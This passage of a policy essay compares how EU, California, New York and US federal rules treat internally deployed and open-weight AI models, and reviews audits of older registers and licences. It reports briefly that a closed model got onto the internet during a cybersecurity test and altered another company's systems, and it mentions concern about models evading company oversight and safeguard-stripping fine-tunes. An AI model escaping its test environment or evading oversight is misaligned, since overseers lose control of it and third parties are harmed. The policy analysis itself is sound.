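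Pistillo calls the Act's application to internal deployment an open question. Even if it does apply, it is unclear what the AI Office should receive. Kwon and Casper expect the Office to get mainly a company's general safety framework, because the Code requires a detailed model report only when a company places a model on the market. This seems inconsistent with their reading of Recital 97, because if an internal model counts as placed on the market, its report should be due as well.

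Officials may later learn how a company used a model internally if the company releases it. According to Delaney and colleagues, the Code requires model reports to describe how the company has used the model, including to develop other models.

### Internal use in California and New York

The two state laws leave less room for argument about scope, because both mention internal use explicitly. They deal with it in four places, in nearly identical words:

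- A large developer's safety framework must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.
- The company must review its assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a frontier model or to "use it extensively internally".
- A report of a critical safety incident must state whether the incident was associated with internal use.
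- The company must send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) connects the reference to oversight with growing concern about AI systems that evade the controls on them. However, the threshold for "catastrophic" risk is high. Gluck describes the shared definition as a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Kwon and Casper worry, among other things, about companies using powerful internal models to analyse their users' private behaviour. Such analysis could affect millions of people without coming near the threshold.

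Neither law defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of users, the length of time, or how much the company relies on the model. Suppose 2,000 employees use a new model to draft emails, while five researchers let it run training experiments overnight. The first use is more extensive by headcount, but the second probably carries more risk. For now, each company decides what the word means. Its framework must describe how it handles the review, but it could comply without setting a numerical threshold for extensive use.

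The duty to send summaries does not depend on this word, but it has other gaps. The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) quotes the text in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A developer must send a summary every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule", which the developer chooses and communicates in writing. Even a quarterly schedule can be slow. If a company reports every 13 weeks and starts to use a model on a random day, there is a 7 in 13 chance that the first six weeks of use, the length of Mythos Preview's internal phase, will fall entirely between two reports. The next summary may describe that period, but by then the model may be public.

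The law also requires a summary of "any assessment", so its content depends on how much the company has assessed. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither state sets a minimum standard for a company's plan to manage risk, so a developer with a minimal plan could follow it and still have little to summarise. Officials don't receive the test results or methods behind a summary, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either law for checking the summary independently.

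Commentators disagree about whether the public will see the summaries of internal-use assessments. Gluck takes the transparency reports to include them. Kwon and Casper read the reports as applying to publicly released models and the summaries as confidential. Their reading looks stronger, because section 22757.13 as enacted, reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the state to set up a way for developers to submit the summaries confidentially. The public may therefore never hear of a model that is used only inside a company.

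SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so a developer on a quarterly schedule should have filed at least three summaries by early December. The Office of Emergency Services does not appear to have published how many summaries it has received or what they contained. It must produce an anonymised annual report on critical safety incidents, but Gluck lists no similar duty for the summaries. Publishing how many summaries it received, and how many companies filed them, would reveal no secrets and would show whether developers are complying. New York's law is not yet in force.

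*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, describes the law as a division of labour in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check what the companies claim. Government checks on internal use are still weak. The report calls on California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and to respond to possible "recursive self-improvement", in which AI fully automates AI research. Companies would probably do this with internal models first.

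California's government has since recommended going further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes measures including independent testing during training and development as well as deployment, and transparency about automated AI research. Testing during training would cover a model before the company had decided whether to release it. These recommendations would become law only if the legislature passed them.

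Until then, officials depend largely on employees to learn anything the summaries leave out. SB 53 protects only whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices an internal model behaving strangely may not qualify. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections.

### The federal bill and its circular problem

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. According to Kwon and Casper, the bill covers anyone who develops an advanced AI system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". Developers would have to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request.

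The sanction is narrower than the duty. The bill would bar a developer from deploying a system without complying, but it defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. The ban would therefore not affect a company that never intended to release its model.

Kwon and Casper also find that the power to request files is circular, because the department might need a company's files to establish that it is entitled to them. The department may demand files only from developers that the law covers. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP to automate its own research and tells nobody. Whether the law covers the company depends on how much computing it used and for what purpose, and the evidence for both is in its files.

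The argument is weaker for well-known companies. Few firms can afford a training run of that size, and most that can afford one already sell powerful models to the public, so the department could write to all of them without inside information. The circular problem matters more for a company that has released nothing, and New York's registration duty partly solves it by requiring large developers to identify themselves.

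But New York's register lists no models, so an official who knew of Heron's developer could not request the stronger version's files without knowing that version existed. Officials could ask each developer to list every model in internal use. This would help a great deal, but they would have to take the developer's word that the list was complete.

### Objections to wider duties

Researchers at a large AI company may create dozens of variants of a model in a week and throw most of them away. Requiring a filing for each one would slow down a lot of harmless work, including safety research. Kwon and Casper accept that a narrow exemption for research could discourage useful experiments.

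To limit this burden, Delaney and colleagues would have companies report only on internal systems that pose a higher risk than anything the company has released. If several similar models were in use, a report on the riskiest would be enough. A single new tool, a bug fix or a rewritten system prompt would not trigger a report. If a new model undermined the company's earlier argument for safety, the company would have 14 days to send an updated argument. Quarterly reports would cover small changes that had added up. Most experiments would involve no paperwork, but the company would still judge which systems were risky.

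Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* raises a different concern, that the quarterly summaries will become a formality because companies must file them even when nothing has changed. This could well happen if nobody at the state office reads them closely. But stating that nothing has changed takes a company little effort, and if the statement later proves false, officials can question the company about it specifically.

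Keeping the information secret is a more serious problem. Details of an unreleased model are valuable to competitors and foreign governments, and a government office that collected them from every leading developer would be an obvious target for hackers. Descriptions of a company's defences could also help a malicious employee get around them. Delaney and colleagues therefore propose putting information about insider threats in a separate confidential annex. Kwon and Casper reply that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and medicines already handle commercial secrets, though they admit that doing the same for AI would require secure facilities and expert staff. California's short summaries avoid some of this risk because they contain little detail, but this also limits what officials can learn from them.

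Governments regulate some dangerous activities before anything is sold, though some critics might say that what happens inside a company is its own business until then. Laboratories in the United States, for example, must register before they may possess certain pathogens, whether or not they have anything to sell. It is harder to decide when a law's duties should begin, because using a model internally is often also a way of testing it.

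Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does rather than what the company calls it. Duties could begin when the company relies on the system's work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. This would cover the five researchers with their overnight experiments, but officials would depend on the company to describe the work honestly. The alternative is a fixed limit, such as the total computing a company may use to run a model internally before it must report. Officials could check this more easily against computing records, but the 2,000 employees' emails might reach the limit long before the experiments did.

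## What the laws require when model weights are published

When Heron's developer publishes the original weights, it may have to file a report, which will be the last one for most of the copies. While Heron ran only on the company's servers, the company could log what users did and switch the model off. It can't do either with a copy on someone else's computer, and it can't get the files back. It also doesn't learn who has changed the weights or what they use them for. Developers would find it almost impossible to report these later changes and uses, so lawmakers have made most of the developer's duties apply at or before publication.

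After model weights are published, regulators depend on the people who alter or use the copies. The EU has rules for some of these people, while California and New York have few such rules. The US federal government reportedly leaves open-weight models out of its voluntary reviews.

### The EU's exemptions for open-source models

Uploading weights to a public website for download counts as placing a model on the EU market, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The provider is the company that developed and uploaded the model, not the website that hosts the file. This applies even if the download is free and the company is outside the EU.

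The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists five duties that the provider of a general-purpose model normally has. It must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that build on the model, and appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. If it releases the model as open source, it needs only the copyright policy and the summary.

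To qualify, the developer has to meet three conditions:

- The licence must let anyone obtain, use, alter and pass on the model. A research-only licence fails, as does one that requires a separate agreement once a product has a certain number of users.
- The developer must not charge for the model, even indirectly. Offering it only on a website with paid advertising counts as charging, but selling optional support does not.
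- The developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, including its limitations.

An open-weight model can therefore fail to meet the EU's definition of open source. An open-source licence may still forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights, as long as the restrictions are proportionate.

The exemption leaves officials with less information. The AI Office can still send questions to a laboratory outside the EU, but the laboratory may have no EU representative and no technical file ready. But officials can download the model and test it without asking anyone, which they can't do with a hosted model.

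The exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk. Heron's training compute was 30 times the EU threshold, so its developer has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and misuse, whether or not it publishes the weights. The Commission also expects the provider to keep assessing a model's risks throughout its life.

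Some of these duties make less sense after publication. Guarding weights against theft achieves little once anyone can download them. The provider must track serious incidents, but it will learn of one involving a downloaded copy only if somebody reports it. The Commission can request a recall, and Heron's developer could respond by deleting its download page, but existing copies would still work.

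The possible fines are still large enough to matter to a developer that gives its models away. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the maximum for a small company is €15 million rather than 3% of turnover. A laboratory with a turnover of €10 million a year could in theory be fined more than its annual turnover.

### Using a downloaded model for a high-risk purpose

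If a bank downloads Heron's weights and uses them to build a tool that scores loan applicants, Heron's developer may never find out. The bank is both the provider and the deployer of this high-risk system, because it developed the system and put it into service under its own name.

Once the high-risk rules start in December 2027, the bank will have to assess the tool, document it and register it in the EU database before using it. As deployer, it will also have to monitor how the tool works, keep the tool's logs for at least six months and assign competent staff to oversee it. The AI Act's general exemption for open-source AI systems doesn't cover high-risk uses.

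It is less clear who has the provider's duties if the bank downloads a finished open-source assistant and uses it as is to score applicants. Under Article 25(1), which Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) discusses, a provider's duties can pass to a deployer, such as one that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Whether the bank has changed the purpose depends on what the assistant's maker wrote about it. According to Mayer Brown, the Commission's draft guidelines treat a system as intended for high-risk uses if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude those uses. In that case the maker would be the provider of a high-risk system. If the maker had ruled out credit scoring in the instructions, the duties would probably pass to the bank.

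Someone who builds on an ordinary open-source model may struggle to carry out these duties, because the model's developer doesn't have to supply the usual documentation. The bank would have to run its own tests on the model or rely on what the developer chose to publish.

Regulators already supervise banks, so they have a reasonable chance of finding a bank's unregistered scoring tool. They are much less likely to find a small employer that hasn't registered and uses a downloaded model on an office computer to sort job applications.

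### The one-third rule for modified models

A person can also become a provider by modifying a model in a way that significantly changes its generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission treats it as an indicator of such a change if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing used to train the original model.

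For large language models of the usual design, the guidelines estimate training compute with a simple formula:

Training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A modifier would become a provider if the modification used more than one-third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

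Now suppose that someone fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens, roughly the text of 500 long novels. This takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^6) = 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 50,000 times less than the threshold. The table translates this into time on a single chip, using the guidelines' own assumptions for Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. (In practice, the modifier would spread the work over several chips.)

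| Modification of the 70-billion-parameter model | Training tokens | Compute | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical small fine-tune | 100 million | 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP | About 1 day |
| Reaches the fallback threshold | 79 billion | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | About 2 years |
| Reaches the one-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | About 135 years |

The fallback threshold applies to modifiers who can't be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it. For a model without systemic risk, it is one-third of 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the Commission generally regards a model as general-purpose. For a model with systemic risk, it is one-third of 10^25 FLOP. Oddly, a modifier in the example who can't work out the original figure has a threshold about 63 times lower than one who can. Even the lower threshold is far more compute than a small fine-tune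 requires.

A modifier that becomes a provider has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the changes and the new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission. Becoming a provider by modifying Heron would take more than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold New York uses to define a frontier model. Only a few companies could make such a modification, and the Commission probably knows most of them already.

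The rule still seems to be in force. The official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists the date as 18 July 2025 and still offered that version in May 2026, though Mayer Brown dates the guidelines to 2026. The Commission does not appear to have revised them by early December. It can change the guidelines whenever it sees a need, and they don't bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final say on what the Act means.

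### Why the threshold is so high

The Commission wanted a test that people could calculate. It chose a relative threshold because a given amount of new training data takes more computing on a larger model. It also argues that training above the threshold can be expected to change a model significantly. It had good reason not to regulate everyone who fine-tunes a model, since a student who teaches one to write in Breton shouldn't need compliance staff. The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications may currently reach the threshold and call the rule "primarily forward-looking".

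But the amount of training is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. People can sometimes remove an open-weight model's safeguards within minutes, as MacCarthy notes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). A model that used to refuse to help with a cyberattack might then comply, even though the modification used only a tiny fraction of the training needed to reach the threshold.

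The Commission might still be able to act in such a case, because the one-third threshold is only an indicator. The underlying test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk has changed significantly. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) interprets this as a case-by-case assessment, with a general presumption of significant change above one-third. The Commission states more firmly in its FAQ that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they pass the threshold. Someone who relied on the FAQ would have a fair complaint if the Commission fined them for a small fine-tune.

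Compute is also an awkward measure for other ways of making new models from old ones. Merging two models takes hardly any training. The guidelines count the training behind the merged weights towards the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, but they don't specify whether it also counts towards the one-third threshold. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's outputs, and the guidelines don't count the compute used to make the stronger model. A distilled model could therefore inherit many of a systemic-risk model's abilities while its own training stayed below the 10^25 threshold.

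It is also unclear who is responsible for a smaller modification. Orrick infers from the guidelines that the original provider remains responsible, even if a stranger made the change. This would be a heavy burden for Heron's developer if it meant supervising every derivative model. A more workable reading is that the developer must consider, before publication, what others could do with a small fine-tune. The Commission's reasoning supports this reading, since it justifies the threshold partly by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how *large* modifications will change the risk.

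Orrick also identifies an exception for modifiers who put the model on the market under their own name or trademark. People who publish derivative models often rename them, so a broad reading of this exception could turn many of them into providers. The Commission's FAQ suggests that the Commission wants to avoid this. Hobbyists might avoid provider status even under a broad reading, because the Act defines making a model available on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity.

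According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a later FAQ from the AI Office describes responsibility as depending on both the level of modification and operational control over the resulting system. The control criterion is useful for open-weight models because the original developer has no control over the copies. According to the same FAQ, the Office prefers to settle problems through technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when these fail. This approach works only if officials know which companies to contact.

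### Open weights and foreign developers in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have no exemption for open-weight models. Making a frontier model's weights available for others to use, modify or copy counts as release, so the developer must provide the usual transparency report. Neither law requires the developer to track what other people do with the weights.

The developer's other duties also become much weaker once the weights are published. California requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but not published ones. Developers must still report critical safety incidents involving their models, but they can only report the incidents they learn about.

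Because fine-tuning counts towards the frontier threshold, it is unclear whether someone who modifies a frontier model becomes a frontier developer. If a start-up fine-tunes Heron, the 3 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Heron might count towards the start-up's total, making it a frontier developer even if its own training took an afternoon. The start-up could argue that it has not trained a model of that size, which seems closer to what lawmakers had in mind. If it did count as a frontier developer, it would owe a transparency report but would have to register in New York only if its revenue was above $500 million.

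Foreign developers can fall under both laws, because neither is limited to American companies. New York's act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A French or Chinese laboratory's model might meet this condition if a firm in Buffalo downloads the weights and runs them there, although the laboratory could object that it has itself done nothing in New York.

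Most open-weight models would fall outside both laws simply because they used too little computing. The 70-billion-parameter model in the example above used about one-sixteenth of the amount that defines a frontier model in either state, so its developer would have no duties under either law, wherever it was based. If a foreign developer was covered and ignored the law, the state could sue, but it might struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no American assets. The firm in Buffalo could keep using its copy in the meantime.

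### The federal review of closed models

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that gives federal agencies access to some AI models up to 30 days before release. Taking part is voluntary, and officials cannot approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The government could learn about a powerful model through this review before the public has it, but the review is neither a licence nor a register.

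The order left open what would count as a frontier model and how voluntary the reviews would really be. Both were still unclear at the end of July, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026). Administration officials discussed the finished framework with leading AI companies on 4 August.

The framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, as measured by benchmarks, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). Open-weight models from American companies are exempt, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported. Chinese models seem to fall outside the framework too, whether or not their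 weights are public.

Ramkumar's sources expected the reviews to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or SpaceX. They warned that companies and officials might disagree about which abilities are state of the art. Industry executives thought skipping the review would be risky, especially if safety problems were found later. OpenAI delayed its latest models while the administration finished the framework, which suggests companies feel some pressure to take part.

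The White House has kept the text of its framework for testing AI models secret. In August it had no plans to release the text, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026), and on 10 September CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that it was still unpublished. The same month, a coalition of groups from the left and right called for its publication. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

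There appears to have been no public version by early December, and no report that the White House had dropped the exemption. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that open-weight models might face review later if their capabilities made a breakthrough. No published rule defines what would count as a breakthrough.

### The arguments over leaving out open weights

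The White House does not seem to have explained the exemption publicly. Ramkumar presents it as part of an attempt to make AI safe without slowing innovation. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes it partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association to defend open models against possible export controls and other restrictions on Chinese ones. He agrees that open models help smaller businesses compete and that banning them all would be a mistake, but doesn't think this justifies exempting them from safety reviews.

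Opponents of reviewing open-weight models argue that it would be pointless because users can remove the safeguards the government tested. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, for example by fine-tuning them. This only partly answers the objection, because a developer can watch for abuse and cut off customers who fine-tune a closed model on its servers, but nobody can do that with a downloaded copy.

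Officials could test an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, since some users will run it that way. The framework is reportedly concerned with how good a model is at hacking, and testing that ability is useful whether or not the safeguards hold. Officials would then know what to prepare for, even if they could not stop the release.

MacCarthy also argues that the exemption lets too much depend on a company's business decision about whether to publish its model's weights. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, which would exempt that version from the review. The example is weaker if Meta's models don't meet the framework's hacking threshold. But any company near the threshold could have an incentive to avoid a government test by giving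 the public access to its model's weights.

### What the government recommended in 2024

In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published a report on powerful models with widely available weights. NTIA's *Recommendations* advised the government to monitor these models rather than restrict them. The agency found too little evidence that the models added enough risk to justify restrictions, but also too little evidence to rule out restrictions permanently.

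NTIA proposed that officials continually collect evidence on specific risks, compare it with thresholds they had set in advance, and consider acting when a threshold was crossed. Officials would also track what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. For example, if a closed model learned to find serious software flaws in March and open models usually caught up within eight months, officials would have until about November to prepare.

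The lead time matters because restrictions work best before an open-weight model has the ability in question. Afterwards, it may be impossible to remove that ability from every copy. NTIA also warned against relying on numerical thresholds for long. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed the older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, although it was too small to meet the government's definition of a powerful model at the time.

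In January 2025, Trump revoked the executive order behind NTIA's 2024 report, but parts of the report's advice remain in the 2026 framework. In that report, NTIA wrote that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. The government now has an arrangement for testing the leading closed models before release, and NTIA had recommended watching those models as an early sign of what open models would later be able to do. Probably the best argument for the exemption is that if closed models reach each dangerous ability first, officials can learn about it without testing the open ones.

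The 2026 framework departs from the rest of NTIA's advice. NTIA wanted the government to decide which powerful models should be tested before developers published their weights, and to make the results public where possible. The framework reportedly exempts those models, and the White House hasn't published its criteria. Testing closed models also gives no warning if an open-weight model reaches a dangerous ability first. If officials review that model only after the ability becomes public, people may already have copies.

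## What audits of older registers and licences found

Most AI registers are too new to show how well companies comply with them, but some other schemes have longer records. Employers in New York City have had to publish audits of their hiring software since 2023, and several governments have tried to list the algorithms their own agencies use. Regulators of medical devices and cars have also had years to decide what should happen when a maker changes the software in an approved product.

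### Missing notices in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias by race and sex, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. The city enacted the law in 2021 and it took effect in 2023, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Like a register, the law relies on companies to disclose AI that outsiders would struggle to detect, but employers post the information on their own websites instead of in a register.

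For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

The study doesn't show that about 95% of the employers were breaking the law, because an employer that doesn't use a covered tool has nothing to publish. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if it replaces human judgement or heavily influences it, for instance by counting for more than any other criterion. A company whose recruiters look at every application alongside the software's score can decide that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to tell anyone.

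If half of the 391 employers used covered tools, about 9% of those required to publish an audit did so. If only 20 employers used covered tools, the figure is 90%. The employers' websites would look the same in both cases. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that a missing report does not show whether the employer violated the law.

The reports that employers did publish may not be typical either. Nearly all of them showed impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. (If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio is 0.8.) The tools' results may really have been that even across groups, but employers with worse results may also have stopped using the tool or decided that the law didn't cover it.

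Even from a complete set of reports, readers would learn little about updates. An employer needs an audit from the past year, but the law doesn't expressly require a new one when the vendor changes the tool. A vendor could retrain its tool a month after the audit, and the old results would stay on the employer's website for another eleven months. The rules also let an auditor leave out some historical data, such as a particular period, if the report discloses this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that auditors largely decide for themselves how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

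### What the city's own checks missed

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of that enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called the department's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

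The Comptroller's team looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the department had missed, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. The department had found one. The numbers don't give a rate of non-compliance, because the violations are only possible ones and one company may account for several. They do show that some of the apparent compliance came from weak checking, so the department's figures made the law seem to work much better than it did.

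Closer checking has limits, though. The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a statement from the Comptroller's office republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), a local blog. An inspector can read a published audit and notice that it is out of date or incomplete. If the employer has posted nothing, the inspector first has to find out whether it uses a covered tool, which takes a complaint, a tip from an employee or a demand for records. Applicants who don't know about the tool are unlikely to complain.

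New York State's audit of how New York City enforces Local Law 144 made 13 recommendations, and the city department responsible agreed to most of them, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They list limited proactive enforcement among the audit's main findings. This matters for the state's new AI register, which also depends on companies identifying themselves, though it has far fewer companies to track.

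### Governments' lists of their own algorithms

Governments' lists of their own AI have also been incomplete, sometimes because agencies didn't file and sometimes because nobody had required them to. These lists should be easier to compile than lists of private companies' AI, because a government can order its agencies to answer and has fewer trade secrets to protect.

The Netherlands has had a public algorithm register since 2022. When the Netherlands Court of Audit asked central government bodies about their AI in 2024, 70 organisations reported 433 systems. Only 5% of these were in the register, according to the court's report *Focus on AI in central government*. The law did not yet require organisations to use the register, so most of the missing entries weren't violations. The organisations told the auditors about the unregistered systems when asked, which suggests they weren't determined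 to hide them, although the court couldn't count any systems they also left out of their answers.

An audit by the New York State Comptroller covering January 2019 to November 2024 found "no inventory of what AI the state is using", according to a statement reproduced by Public Personnel Law (2025). Agencies' uses of AI included monitoring prisoners' phone calls and catching fraudulent applications for driver's licences.

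A local law requires New York City to publish a list of its agencies' AI tools every year. A 2026 state audit criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools, according to City & State (2026). A city spokesperson replied that the latest list documented a record number of tools. That could mean agencies are reporting more fully, or only that they are using more AI. Finding out would require comparing the list with independent evidence, such as purchasing records or a search of the agencies' computers.

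### The prediction that registration would fail

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, an essay by Guha, Lawrence and other lawyers and computer scientists at Stanford University, predicted that regulators would struggle with the number of AI models to register and with companies' attempts to avoid registering them. The essay does not oppose registration itself, and one of its authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had also co-written the 2023 proposal for a national registry of large models.

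Their argument about volume starts from Hugging Face, a website where people share models, which had more than 120,000 of them at the time. If 1% had to be registered, officials would have received 1,200 filings from that website alone. Checking a filing may require an in-depth audit, and the regulator may lack both the staff and the legal power to do one. The more filings arrive, the more likely officials are to overlook errors and miss the few models that pose serious risks.

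So far, governments have mostly avoided this problem by requiring few filings. New York, for example, registers only the largest developers. The prediction could still be right, since a narrow register is manageable largely because it leaves out most of the models that Guha and colleagues worried about counting.

Their main example of evasion is the chipmaker Nvidia. When the United States restricted exports of powerful AI chips to China, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell below the limit. A model developer could do something similar by staying just under a size threshold, or by adjusting a model so that it fails the test that would trigger registration. Sometimes this is what the regulator wants, because the company has built something less risky. But a developer might be able to restore a model's missing ability later. Guha and colleagues point out that fine-tuning, better prompts and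 added software tools can take a model past a threshold after officials have decided that it doesn't need to register.

Among older registers, the one for clinical trials offers the closest thing to a compliance record. American law requires trial sponsors to put their results in a federal database. A 2020 investigation by the journal *Science* found that almost 55% of a sample of trials violated the reporting requirements. The duty to report was clear, so these violations were failures to file. Sponsors risked penalties of thousands of dollars a day, but officials had been reluctant to impose them.

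That should worry anyone designing an AI register, for two reasons. Sponsors had to add information to the database after their trials ended, much as a developer would have to add information to a register after updating a model. And New York's daily penalty for not filing is smaller than the one many sponsors ignored. However, a frontier developer is more conspicuous than the sponsor of a small trial and might care more about bad publicity.

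Some evidence also supports registration. Guha and colleagues cite a study by one of their co-authors, Colleen Honigsberg, which suggests that hedge funds misreported less after they had to register. They also argue that a register helps officials use accident reports. If three hospitals report a fault in what may be the same model under three different names, officials need a record that connects the names. A register of models would be much more useful for this than a list of companies.

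### Change-control plans for medical devices

Licensing gives regulators more power to deal with updates, because they can attach conditions to an approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires the maker of a medical device to apply again before making a significant change. Makers that want to improve their AI devices regularly could therefore have to apply repeatedly. As an alternative, the FDA can review a "predetermined change control plan" with the original application.

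The agency published its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it the following August. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should have three parts:

- a description of the changes that the maker intends to make
- the method by which it will develop, test and introduce them
- an assessment of how they will affect the device's benefits and risks.

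Suppose, as an invented example, that a program looks for signs of stroke on brain scans. Its maker expects hospitals to buy new scanners and wants to retrain the program on the images they produce. In the plan, the maker describes this retraining and promises to test each new version on 2,000 scans kept out of the training data. It also promises to release a version only if it finds at least 92% of strokes and raises false alarms on no more than 8% of healthy patients. Because the program might improve on new scanners but get worse on old ones, among other risks the maker considers, the plan includes a separate test for each type.

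If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can retrain the program, run the tests and release the new version without another application. A version that finds only 90% of strokes fails the test, so the maker can't release it under the plan. If the maker wants the program to look for tumours as well, it generally has to apply again, because that changes what the device is for. It usually also has to apply again to loosen the 92% limit, because the FDA accepted the plan with that limit in it.

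Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) describes the changes in these plans as "pre-authorized". This is the main difference from the EU's exception for changes that a provider foresaw, under which most providers approve their own lists. According to Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025), the final guidance changed little from the draft, except that it extended the plans from machine learning to AI more broadly.

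A plan doesn't give the FDA a complete record of what is in use, because the maker documents the updates itself and doesn't have to submit each one for review. After five rounds of retraining, the agency's file may still describe the original stroke program. But the file also contains the limits that every later version had to meet, so officials know how much the program could have changed if the maker followed the plan. A notification under the AI registers described earlier usually contains no such limits.

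### What device recalls show

Approval doesn't prevent faults from turning up later. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps*, published in the journal *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. They linked 60 of the devices (6.3%) to a total of 182 recalls, or about three for each recalled device. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. About 43% of the recalls happened within a year of authorisation. (A recall of software often means that the maker sends out a correction, rather than taking the product back.)

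The early recalls suggest that the FDA's review missed some faults that became apparent once hospitals started using the devices. They don't show how often updates caused the faults, since a program can be faulty from the start. The study also can't show whether change-control plans help, because the FDA authorised all 950 devices before it issued its final guidance on the plans.

A low number of recalls is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that 94% of the devices worked well or that nobody noticed some of the problems. For example, individual doctors are unlikely to notice if a program misses 8% of strokes instead of 6%.

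The recalls do show that the FDA can act on a fault after approval. Makers have to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. They also generally know which hospitals bought the product, whereas the developer of an open-weight model usually has no customer list.

### Software versions in cars

Car regulation has a more direct way to link an approval to the software that is actually running. In the EU, Japan and many other places, a maker can't sell a new type of vehicle until an authority has checked a representative example against technical rules and granted "type approval". (In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles.) UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, covers changes the maker later makes to the software, often over the internet after the car has been sold.

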